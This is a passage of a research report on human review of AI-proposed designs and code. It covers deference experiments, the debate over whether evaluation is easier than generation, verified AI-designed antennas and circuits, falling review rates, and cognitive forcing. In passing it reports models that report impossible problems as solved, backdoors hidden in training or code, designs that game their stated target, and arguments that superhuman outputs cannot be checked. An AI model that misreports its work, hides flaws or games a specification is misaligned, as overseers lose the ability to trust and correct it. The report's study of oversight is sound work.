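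Working engineers might defer less than students. Nandy and colleagues cite forecasting experiments in which experts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They also cite research showing that people, and experts in particular, prefer human judgement when the outcome can't be known in advance, as is common in design. But the developers in the interviews were experienced professionals, and they still deferred to agents on unfamiliar subjects. Knowledge of the particular subject probably matters more than job title. A bridge engineer who rejects an AI's advice about steel may still accept its advice about river erosion, which they are less able to check.

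### Why a fluent model may be harder to resist

Together, the experiments suggest that engineers under-rely on AI when they can judge a design themselves, particularly if the AI's priorities differ from theirs or the design looks strange. They over-rely on it when the trade-off is difficult, the subject is unfamiliar, or the plan looks complete and they see no reason to check further. Both can happen in one review. For example, an engineer might dispute the thickness a model proposes for a bracket but never check whether the design accounts for corrosion.

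The bracket experiments may understate how often people would follow a modern language model. Participants always saw the alternative next to the recommended bracket, with the same information about each. A model that proposes only one bracket makes rejection harder, because the engineer then has to come up with another design or ask for one.

The simulated adviser also gave no written argument. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, whereas showing sources helped them accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. A language model can produce a persuasive reason for almost any bracket. It may also hide a problem it has detected, since *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models can recognise that a problem has no solution and still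 report it as solved.

A confident tone may add to the effect. When people make decisions in groups, their confidence tends to move towards that of the others, which psychologists call confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigated whether this also happens with AI. According to the National University of Singapore's summary, *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us*, overconfident people who worked with a very confident AI often became even surer of themselves, though their predictions didn't necessarily improve. An engineer who feels more certain after reading a model's explanation may therefore take that feeling as a sign that they have checked the design.

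Deference also depends on how accurate the AI is. The simulated advice was wrong in six of the 21 pairs that had a better answer, making it 71% accurate. Participants estimated this quite well, with a median of 60% or 70% depending on the group. Nandy and colleagues note that 71% may be close to the level at which people begin to lose trust in an automated system. People have much less reason to doubt a model that gives 50 good answers in a row. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) argues from design research that good early results and speed both encourage people to rely on AI more over time.

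A language model could also make some mistakes easier to find. An engineer can ask it for alternatives, question an assumption, or notice that its stated reasons don't support its choice, none of which was possible with the simulated adviser. To measure the overall effect, researchers could give working engineers the same good and bad bracket recommendations, once with a fluent argument and once without, a comparison that none of these experiments made.

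## Can a flawed design be recognised before or during building?

Deferring to an AI does less harm if people can easily spot a bad design, on paper or once they start building it. Many AI researchers think people usually can, because checking work tends to take less effort than producing it. Others think this holds only for the kinds of fault people already know to look for.

### Whether checking is easier than designing

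In December 2022, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment research), proposed that AI systems should produce most of this research while people evaluate it. His plan, described in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, relies on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", and he found examples of it almost everywhere. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never make. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking that it works is quick.

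Leike's best numerical evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they still agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree on

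0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625,

or 62.5% of papers. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. So the reviewers do detect something real, as Leike argued, but a dozen hours of reading leaves a lot of doubt. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since they may share the same blind spots.

Leike himself listed exceptions, such as that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is someone's real signature. Two others matter a lot for AI-proposed designs. One is work by an author who wants to hide a flaw. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it. The other is code that people don't dare to run until they have reviewed it. Leike thought rewriting such code from scratch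 could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks unnoticed flaws are common even when nobody is hiding them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considered things he had bought for his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expected that thorough research into any one of them would usually reveal flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expected work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way, though he gave it some chance of succeeding. One commenter replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features, but both were relying on impressions.

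Wentworth's example of outsourced software is more persuasive. Suppose a contractor delivers a large block of code for an app. To prove that it does what the customer wants, someone has to state exactly what the customer wants, which can take as much work as writing the code. Another commenter added that people who write their own code can stick to methods they understand, whereas a reviewer has to work with whatever methods the author chose.

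A reviewer can get around this by rejecting whatever they can't follow. For example, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop, but it is easy to write programs that obviously will, and a reviewer who accepts only those will still get plenty of useful ones. In design, though, this policy rejects good ideas that look wrong, such as GPT-5's centrifuge step.

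Yudkowsky thinks the policy would also mean discarding every AI output that could matter most. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* discusses "pivotal" outputs, meaning plans or designs powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He argued that if people can't already carry out such a plan, it must rely on things the AI knows and they don't, so they can't work out all its consequences. If they could, the AI would be weaker than people in that field. He concluded that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable", where an AGI is an AI with general abilities at or above the human level.

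His analogy was that people in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because that depends on physics they didn't know.

This is a strong argument against checking a design by predicting everything it will do. But if those people somehow managed to build the air conditioner, they could put a hand in front of it and learn that it cooled the air without knowing why. Yudkowsky's argument is much harder to answer when the first real trial is also the event that matters, as with releasing an engineered organism, or when the designer is trying to deceive the people checking. Leike doesn't claim to have settled those cases. In 2026 he told Transformer (*No, alignment isn’t solved*) that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

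Much of the dispute is therefore about whether there is a test that would expose a flaw, and whether people can run it before the flaw does harm. A football scoreboard shows which team won, but Wentworth could find no comparable test for which refrigerator would serve him best over the years, and he doubted he could even write down what "best" meant.

### Judging a plan before using it

People may be poor at telling from a description alone which plan will work. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer 300 maths and trivia questions using AI-written plans. For each question, participants read two plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, with a calculator or a web search. The researchers used everyone's speed and accuracy,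 adjusted for skill, to estimate which plan had actually helped more.

Most users preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. People did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so these low rates aren't explained by different plans suiting different people. GPT-4o, judging the same pairs, did slightly better on maths, at 59%, and about the same on trivia, at 56%.

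Users may have judged somewhat better than these figures suggest. The study recorded 4,388 attempts with 600 plans, about seven per plan, so it must sometimes be wrong about which plan was better. When two plans were about equally good, users also had little difference to detect. But for trivia, an AI agent that tried out the plans gave a better indication than people's reading did. The plan that worked better for the agent was also better for people 63% of the time for trivia and 57% for maths.

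One trivia question was which country invented the sport played by a team called the Auckland Aces. Users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the question into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the right answer. The fault in the preferred plan came from how it worked with the search engine, so it would have been hard to find by reading the plan alone.

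Other faults were visible. In one maths problem, every user chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a pointless instruction to round the result. Users may have seen the pointless step as a sign of carelessness.

Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. Most failures happened when a person or an AI agent carried out a correct step badly. A plan can therefore fail the people who have to follow it even after a reviewer has confirmed that every step is correct. For example, a workshop drawing can be free of errors and still specify a cut that the machinist will probably get wrong.

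These were small tasks with a three-minute limit on each, and an engineer studying a drawing has more time and knowledge. But the way a design is displayed can also affect people's choices, even when they have good data. In the Carnegie Mellon drone experiment, students chose most accurately when they saw only performance figures. The easiest problem offered two drones, and almost everyone who saw only the figures chose the better performer, which looked odd. Xu and colleagues report that when pictures appeared beside the same figures, 55 of 155 participants switched to the more conventional drone.

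Some participants had sensible reasons for their choices. One thought a symmetrical drone would be easier to manufacture, another doubted that the design with the best figures would work in real life, and a third reasoned that an odd shape might bring unique advantages. The picture gave people grounds to suspect a fault, but they would have needed a test flight to check. Participants were also less accurate when choosing from eight or 16 drones than from two. This is a problem because generating many options is one of the main purposes of AI design tools.

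### What carrying out an idea adds

The best direct evidence on what people learn by building comes from AI research. An earlier study found that experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those ideas led to better research. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, without saying whether it came from a person (19 ideas) or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 ideas). All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

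The table shows the average scores out of ten before and after the work.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas on paper, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

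Reviewers who saw only a proposal had to guess how the experiments would turn out. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". Reviewers of the finished work could see, for example, that an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic hardly did better than simply asking it for empathy. They also criticised missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

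Carrying out the ideas also showed that some were impractical. Six of the AI ideas called for people to assess the results, and in each case the researcher switched to automatic assessment to save time and money. One had proposed recruiting native speakers of many languages, which was a large part of why reviewers had found it exciting. After the switch, a reviewer complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Leaving out all six didn't change the overall result.

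Researchers given AI ideas worked an average of 94 hours, against 113 for the other group. That probably doesn't explain the drop, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for following the original idea. The age of the model matters more, because a newer one could close the gap by having better ideas or widen it by describing weak ideas more convincingly. A critic of Leike's plan, commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, shared Armstrong's worry that choosing whatever looks best also rewards proposals that mislead. Si and colleagues didn't test for this, but their results are roughly what the critic would have predicted.

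Finding out was expensive. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work, so no laboratory could check every AI idea this way.

### Designs that work without a simple explanation

For some physical designs, testing is much cheaper, and people have used AI-proposed designs that they couldn't explain.

An early example is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006. Engineers designed it with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best performers. The result looked like a bent paper clip. Nobody had a simple reason for each bend, but the physics was familiar, and software could calculate how well any bent wire would transmit in each direction. The engineers also built the antenna and measured its signal on the ground before it flew. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the first antenna still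 met its original specification but no longer suited the mission, so the engineers changed the requirements and ran the algorithm again.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has used a similar approach for wireless chips. The engineers specify how the chip should treat a signal, and the system works backwards to a layout. A neural network predicts how each candidate would behave, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for better ones, according to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*. The layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The group manufactured a handful of the designs and found that they worked, some better than existing chips. But Sengupta says in SciTechDaily that the process has "pitfalls that still require human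 designers to correct".

Google's case has the most thorough check. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve computer code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies a starting program and an automatic way of scoring it. The models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores each result and keeps only correct programs with high scores. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already highly optimised. After verifying that the circuit still gave correct results, Google put the change into an upcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU. In an update from Google DeepMind (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean described an AlphaEvolve circuit in the next generation of TPUs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient"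 that it went directly into the silicon.

A replacement circuit is unusually easy to check, even if no one finds its design intuitive, because the old circuit already defines the right answers. If the circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers, a computer can compare the old and new versions on all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible pairs. With 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion comparisons a second, so engineers use software that tries to prove the two circuits equivalent.

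| Design | What people understood | How they tested it | What the test couldn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's antenna | The physics, but no simple reason for each bend | Measured its signal, then flew it | Whether NASA's requirements would change |
| Princeton's wireless chips | The behaviour they wanted, but not why the layout produced it | Manufactured a handful and measured them | How thousands of chips would hold up over years |
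| AlphaEvolve's circuit change | What the circuit had to calculate and which bits the change removed | Verified that it still calculated correctly | Whether the rest of the chip was well designed |

These cases count against the idea that people must be able to explain a design before they can safely use it. In each one, engineers knew exactly what the part was supposed to do and could measure whether it did so before anyone depended on it. But each design was a small component with a narrow job, far from the world-changing plans that worry Yudkowsky, and organisations publicise their successes more than their failures.

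### Faults that survive building

Building a design readily exposes faults such as parts that don't fit, springs that buckle, or an air conditioner that blows warm air, but it is less good at showing what caused them. Wentworth imagined an expensive product that works only if 100 people each do their part correctly, and that the company can't afford to test repeatedly. If it fails at launch, the person who made one connector can't tell whether the connector caused the failure.

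Other faults show up only when a design is compared with a different one. Wentworth and the researcher Paul Christiano once argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These machines blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the room from outside and undoes some of the cooling. The owner feels a cold breeze and may never find out that a two-hose model would have cooled the room better. Someone who builds only the design an AI recommends may likewise never find out that another design would have worked better.

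Rare failures are easy to miss because people usually test too few copies. Suppose one in every 1,000 brackets of a certain design will break in use. If a company tests 100, the chance of seeing even one break is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or less than 10%. If the company then installs 10,000, about ten will break. As a rule of thumb, after *n* tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 3,000 clean tests to show that fewer than one bracket in 1,000 will break, and even then only if the tests resemble real use. Engineers can do better by loading a few brackets until they snap, which shows how much strength is in reserve. That works for overloading, but it won't reveal a rare software fault or an unusual combination of wind and ice.

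Slow harm can go unnoticed even through years of successful use. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safer replacement for the toxic or flammable gases in refrigerators, and air conditioners later used them too. The new chemicals cooled well and didn't poison anyone. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning that they could destroy the ozone layer. By then, people had been building and testing machines that used them for more than 40 years. Detecting the harm required measuring the upper atmosphere, which nobody building a refrigerator had any reason to do.

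A deliberately hidden flaw is even harder to detect, because whoever hides it can choose one that the expected tests won't trigger. For example, code with a backdoor can work correctly until it receives a particular input. If the code might attack the computer it runs on, even running it as a test is dangerous, which is why Leike treated this case as an exception.

Finally, a design may do exactly what someone asked for when they asked for the wrong thing. Suppose an office manager asks an AI for a ventilation layout that keeps the thermostat at 21 degrees, and it proposes aiming the cold air at the thermostat. The layout will pass every temperature test there, and repeating the test will only make the layout look better. People at the far end of the office will notice the problem on the first hot afternoon, so it probably won't last long if the manager listens to them. A similar mistake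 could last much longer if the people it harms live downstream of what was built or haven't been born yet.

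## Can human review keep pace with AI output?

A careful reviewer can catch some faults that building doesn't expose, but only in work that someone reviews. Most measurements come from software, where people now review more changes than they used to, but a smaller share of the total. It is much less clear whether software quality has declined.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was keen on AI and put no limit on developers' use of the coding tools, so output probably grew more there than it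 would at most companies.

Developers adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's monthly output before and after. They also adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer's output rose by 50% after adopting AI while those colleagues' output rose by 20%, the estimated effect of AI would be an increase of about 25% (1.5 ÷ 1.2).

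The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level with continued use. AI users and non-users shared the rest of the increase, so He and colleagues couldn't tell how much of it came from AI. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

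The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that people commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but the number of changes they approved without comment doubled.

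The table applies these shares to a team that starts with 100 changes. The last column uses the company's actual growth.

| What people did | Before: 100 changes | Output doubles: 200 changes | Output grows 3.1 times: 310 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 42 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 94 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 64 | 99 |

If output doubles, people review 136 changes instead of 89, yet the number that no person reviews rises from 11 to 64. With the company's actual growth, it rises to 99. People were therefore doing more reviewing than ever, and even the number of commented reviews went up. (A silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.)

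The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers. At the worst point in 2025, one merged change in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure fell in 2026, mainly because more changes were merged without waiting for human review. Among changes that human reviewers commented on, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before output grew.

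AI coding was probably the main reason for the shift, but the study can't prove it. Automated review reached everyone at about the same time, whether or not they used AI, so comparing developers before and after they adopted AI can't isolate its effect. Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written work without scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were just as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

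None of this led to an obvious rise in faults. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers also didn't open unusually many bug fixes after merging AI-authored work.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pressure in public AI projects. They analysed 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI tools. The true share must be higher, since some tools leave no trace.

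People reviewed a steady share of ordinary changes, about 77% of those merged in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. They reviewed 71% of the June changes that had traces of AI, but weighting projects by their number of regular contributors removes the gap. The gap may therefore come from a few busy projects rather than a general habit of reviewing such changes less often.

The human review rate fell sharply for what Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects active throughout, their rate fell much less, to about 44%. Bodkin and colleagues chose the accounts by volume alone and don't know how much of their work AI wrote. The accounts' share of merged changes has tripled, to 15%. Based on the combined monthly counts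 for all three groups, people reviewed about 76% of merged changes in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026.

Open-source maintainers may have kept up the review rate partly by merging less. Projects merged 75% of pull requests within eight weeks of submission in early 2024, but only 57% in the second quarter of 2026. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. An open-source maintainer can leave a stranger's change waiting indefinitely, but an engineer whose employer counts merged changes has a strong reason to get them merged.

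### Why comments are a poor measure of attention

Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, the number of comments reviewers attached to particular lines, per thousand changed lines, had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for others. It seems from this that reviewers were paying half as much attention, or less.

Most of the fall comes from larger changes, though. In the study's monthly counts, the average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 366 lines to 603, while comments on each fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. AI-assisted changes averaged 772 lines in June 2026 and also drew about 1.1 comments each.

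This matters if the extra lines contain new logic, because reviewers are then spreading nearly the same number of comments over much more code that could go wrong. If the extra lines are in automatically generated files, reviewers may have lost nothing by skipping them. Bodkin and colleagues counted generated files and copied outside code as changed lines, and they left out the summaries that reviewers write about a change as a whole.

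Reviewers may also comment less because they have changed what they look for. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. A reviewer who once left ten comments about variable names may now write just one, to say that the whole approach is wrong, and that is arguably a better review.

More comments can also be a bad sign. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-generated changes drew 1.39 times as many comments as human-written ones, probably because reviewers found more to question. Reading time would be a better measure of attention, but public repositories don't record it. Bodkin and colleagues treat the fall in comments only as a sign that attention may be slipping, and propose oral examinations to test understanding directly.

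### What reviewers report

Surveys from the second half of 2026 consistently found that the review workload has grown. At the large company that Newman and colleagues studied in July and August, 56% of developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. In addition, 47% said they now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, and 60% said they more often saw changes that were too large. One interviewee said that rushed colleagues wanted an approval rather than a review.

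Developers in the same survey did not, however, report a significant rise in changes that merged without a review they had wanted to give. Among those asked about using AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. These answers don't suggest a general collapse in review, though people are not always good judges of their own reviewing.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. About 78% had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Many had become more selective about what they reviewed. Two-thirds wanted an AI-authored change to pass its automated tests before they reviewed it, and 65% were likely to put off or skip one with a vague, generic description.

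These practitioners also said they trusted AI-authored work less. They considered a change that tidies up code without altering what it does and that has passed its tests. 52% would probably accept such a change without further explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 20% if an AI did. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller. The caution still makes sense, because tests may not reveal that a change meant only to tidy up code has altered what it does.

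This caution takes time. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) reports interviews in which one participant estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation takes "three to four times as long" as generating it. At that rate, code that the AI writes in ten minutes takes 30 or 40 minutes to review, which could still be far less time than writing it by hand. But a colleague usually does the reviewing, so an author who saves time by producing five such changes in an hour creates about three hours of work for someone else.

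### Approving what agents do

Reviewers of a finished change see only the code. While writing it, a coding agent may also run commands, read files or connect to outside services, and it may stop to ask permission first. If it deletes a database or reads a file of passwords, the change it submits may not show it.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

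Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of the risks didn't seem more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the number of incidents they hear about and the number of actions they approve.

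Developers reported these habits themselves, and a quick approval can be reasonable. Someone who has watched an agent run the same harmless test 50 times has little reason to study the 51st request. But only 20% said they logged or audited agents' actions, so most would have trouble checking later whether their quick approvals were wise.

The developers seemed aware that they were falling behind. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

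### Was the missing review worth much?

One explanation for the flat revert rate is that the reviews people stopped doing had caught few mistakes. Even before the mandate, people at the company approved about half of all changes without commenting. Automated reviewers now examine most changes and may catch many of the small mistakes that people used to point out.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agent-written code "provides no genuine assurance". It bases this on the familiar shortcuts that overloaded reviewers take, such as trusting code that looks right and passes its tests. This doesn't show that review is useless when reviewers have time for it.

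The C++ study gives good reason to doubt the stronger claim. AI-generated changes there caused about 1.3 times as many build failures as human-written ones, but developers reverted them less often once they had merged. Reviewers had also raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before merging. Their scrutiny may therefore partly explain the lower revert rate, and the study can't show what the rate would have been without it.

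The other explanation is that dropping reviews does harm that these measures don't capture. Developers usually revert a change when someone notices a problem soon and undoing the whole change is the easiest remedy. If someone finds a flaw six months later, when other code depends on the change, developers will probably write a fix instead. They may never revert code that is merely slow, repetitive or hard to modify. And if fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer of its faults, which would keep the revert rate low even though the faults remain.

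The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays flat. If reverts stayed at 2% of changes while the number of changes grew from 1,000 to 3,100, reverts would rise from 20 to 62, and customers would experience about three times as many failures.

The evidence on later bug fixes is weaker still. He and colleagues checked whether the author of a change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier overall. The comparison is sensible but crude, because about 45% of all changes were followed by such a fix and the researchers couldn't tell whether it repaired that particular change. They also didn't count fixes by colleagues or after two weeks.

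In the same study, the researchers estimate that with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer's bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers might have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they might have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

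There are a few signs elsewhere of problems that develop more slowly. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a report by DORA, Google's software research programme, based on 1,110 written survey responses from Google engineers. The report found that greater use of AI went with both higher output and more instability. In the C++ study, the computing power used by AI-generated code had grown to 1.31 times its baseline by early 2026, compared with 1.25 times for human-written code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. None of this evidence is strong, and none of it links these problems to a lack of human review.

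He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out other harms. That seems right, because the flat revert rate is good evidence against the prediction that software starts breaking as soon as people stop reading all of it, but weak evidence about slow or rare harm. Both explanations could be partly true, if many of the dropped reviews would have been silent approvals of simple changes and a few would have caught something serious. The effect of dropping reviews depends heavily on which changes went unreviewed, and the study doesn't report whether the company kept its human reviewers for the riskiest work.

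### Data that could settle it

The quickest test would be to review a random sample of the merged changes that no person had reviewed. A company could mix these with a sample of changes that people had reviewed and give them all to experienced engineers without saying which were which. If the engineers found few serious problems in the unreviewed changes, the company would have lost little by skipping those reviews. This test would take weeks rather than years and would count flaws that no customer had noticed yet, but it would miss any that even a careful reader can't see.

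Companies could also trace every outage, security flaw and bug report back to the change that caused it, and record whether a person had commented on that change, approved it without comment or never looked at it. If skipping review causes problems that surface later, the gap in problems between unreviewed and reviewed changes should widen as the changes age. However, teams probably skip review on their safest changes, which would make skipping look harmless.

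A lottery would remove that problem. The company in He and colleagues' study already merges about a third of its changes without human review, so it could choose some of them at random from a pool of similar changes, then follow both groups for a year or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

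7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

changes. If 2% of reviewed changes and 3% of unreviewed ones cause a fault, that comes to about 3,800 in each group, which a company of this size could manage within months. For serious failures that affect 0.1% of reviewed changes and 0.15% of unreviewed ones, each group would need about 78,000. The two groups together would use up four-fifths of all the pull requests that He and colleagues collected in 28 months, so several companies would probably have to pool their data.

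## Which review practices improve human checking?

Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers catch bad proposals. Almost none of the tests used physical designs, and several measured what reviewers did or felt rather than how many faults they caught. For some popular practices, the only evidence is practitioners' reports that they work for them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

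Ghanem wants reviewers to form their own judgement before they see a machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that people have to think. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main ingredient and suggested replacing the wrong one. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion,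 or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much better on those meals with no AI at all. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs were correct about

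(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67,

or 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. So forcing probably made people reject some good advice along with the bad. That is a reasonable trade for something as dangerous to get wrong as a bridge.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works best. Making people wait half a minute may work just as well. People also viewed the forcing designs less favorably and found them more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

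A newer trial with generative AI found no advantage in having clinicians judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, report on 70 clinicians who diagnosed cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI gave its opinion either before or after the clinician did, then wrote a summary comparing the two opinions. Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used their usual resources.

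One possible reason is that the AI copied the clinicians. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later check of 58 cases. When the AI answered second, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first, even though it had been instructed to reason independently. A second opinion that repeats the first is a weak check, so reviewers who judge first should keep their answer from the AI until it has given its own.

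People who judge first can still be swayed afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The study measured how far they moved as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. The average was 0.51.

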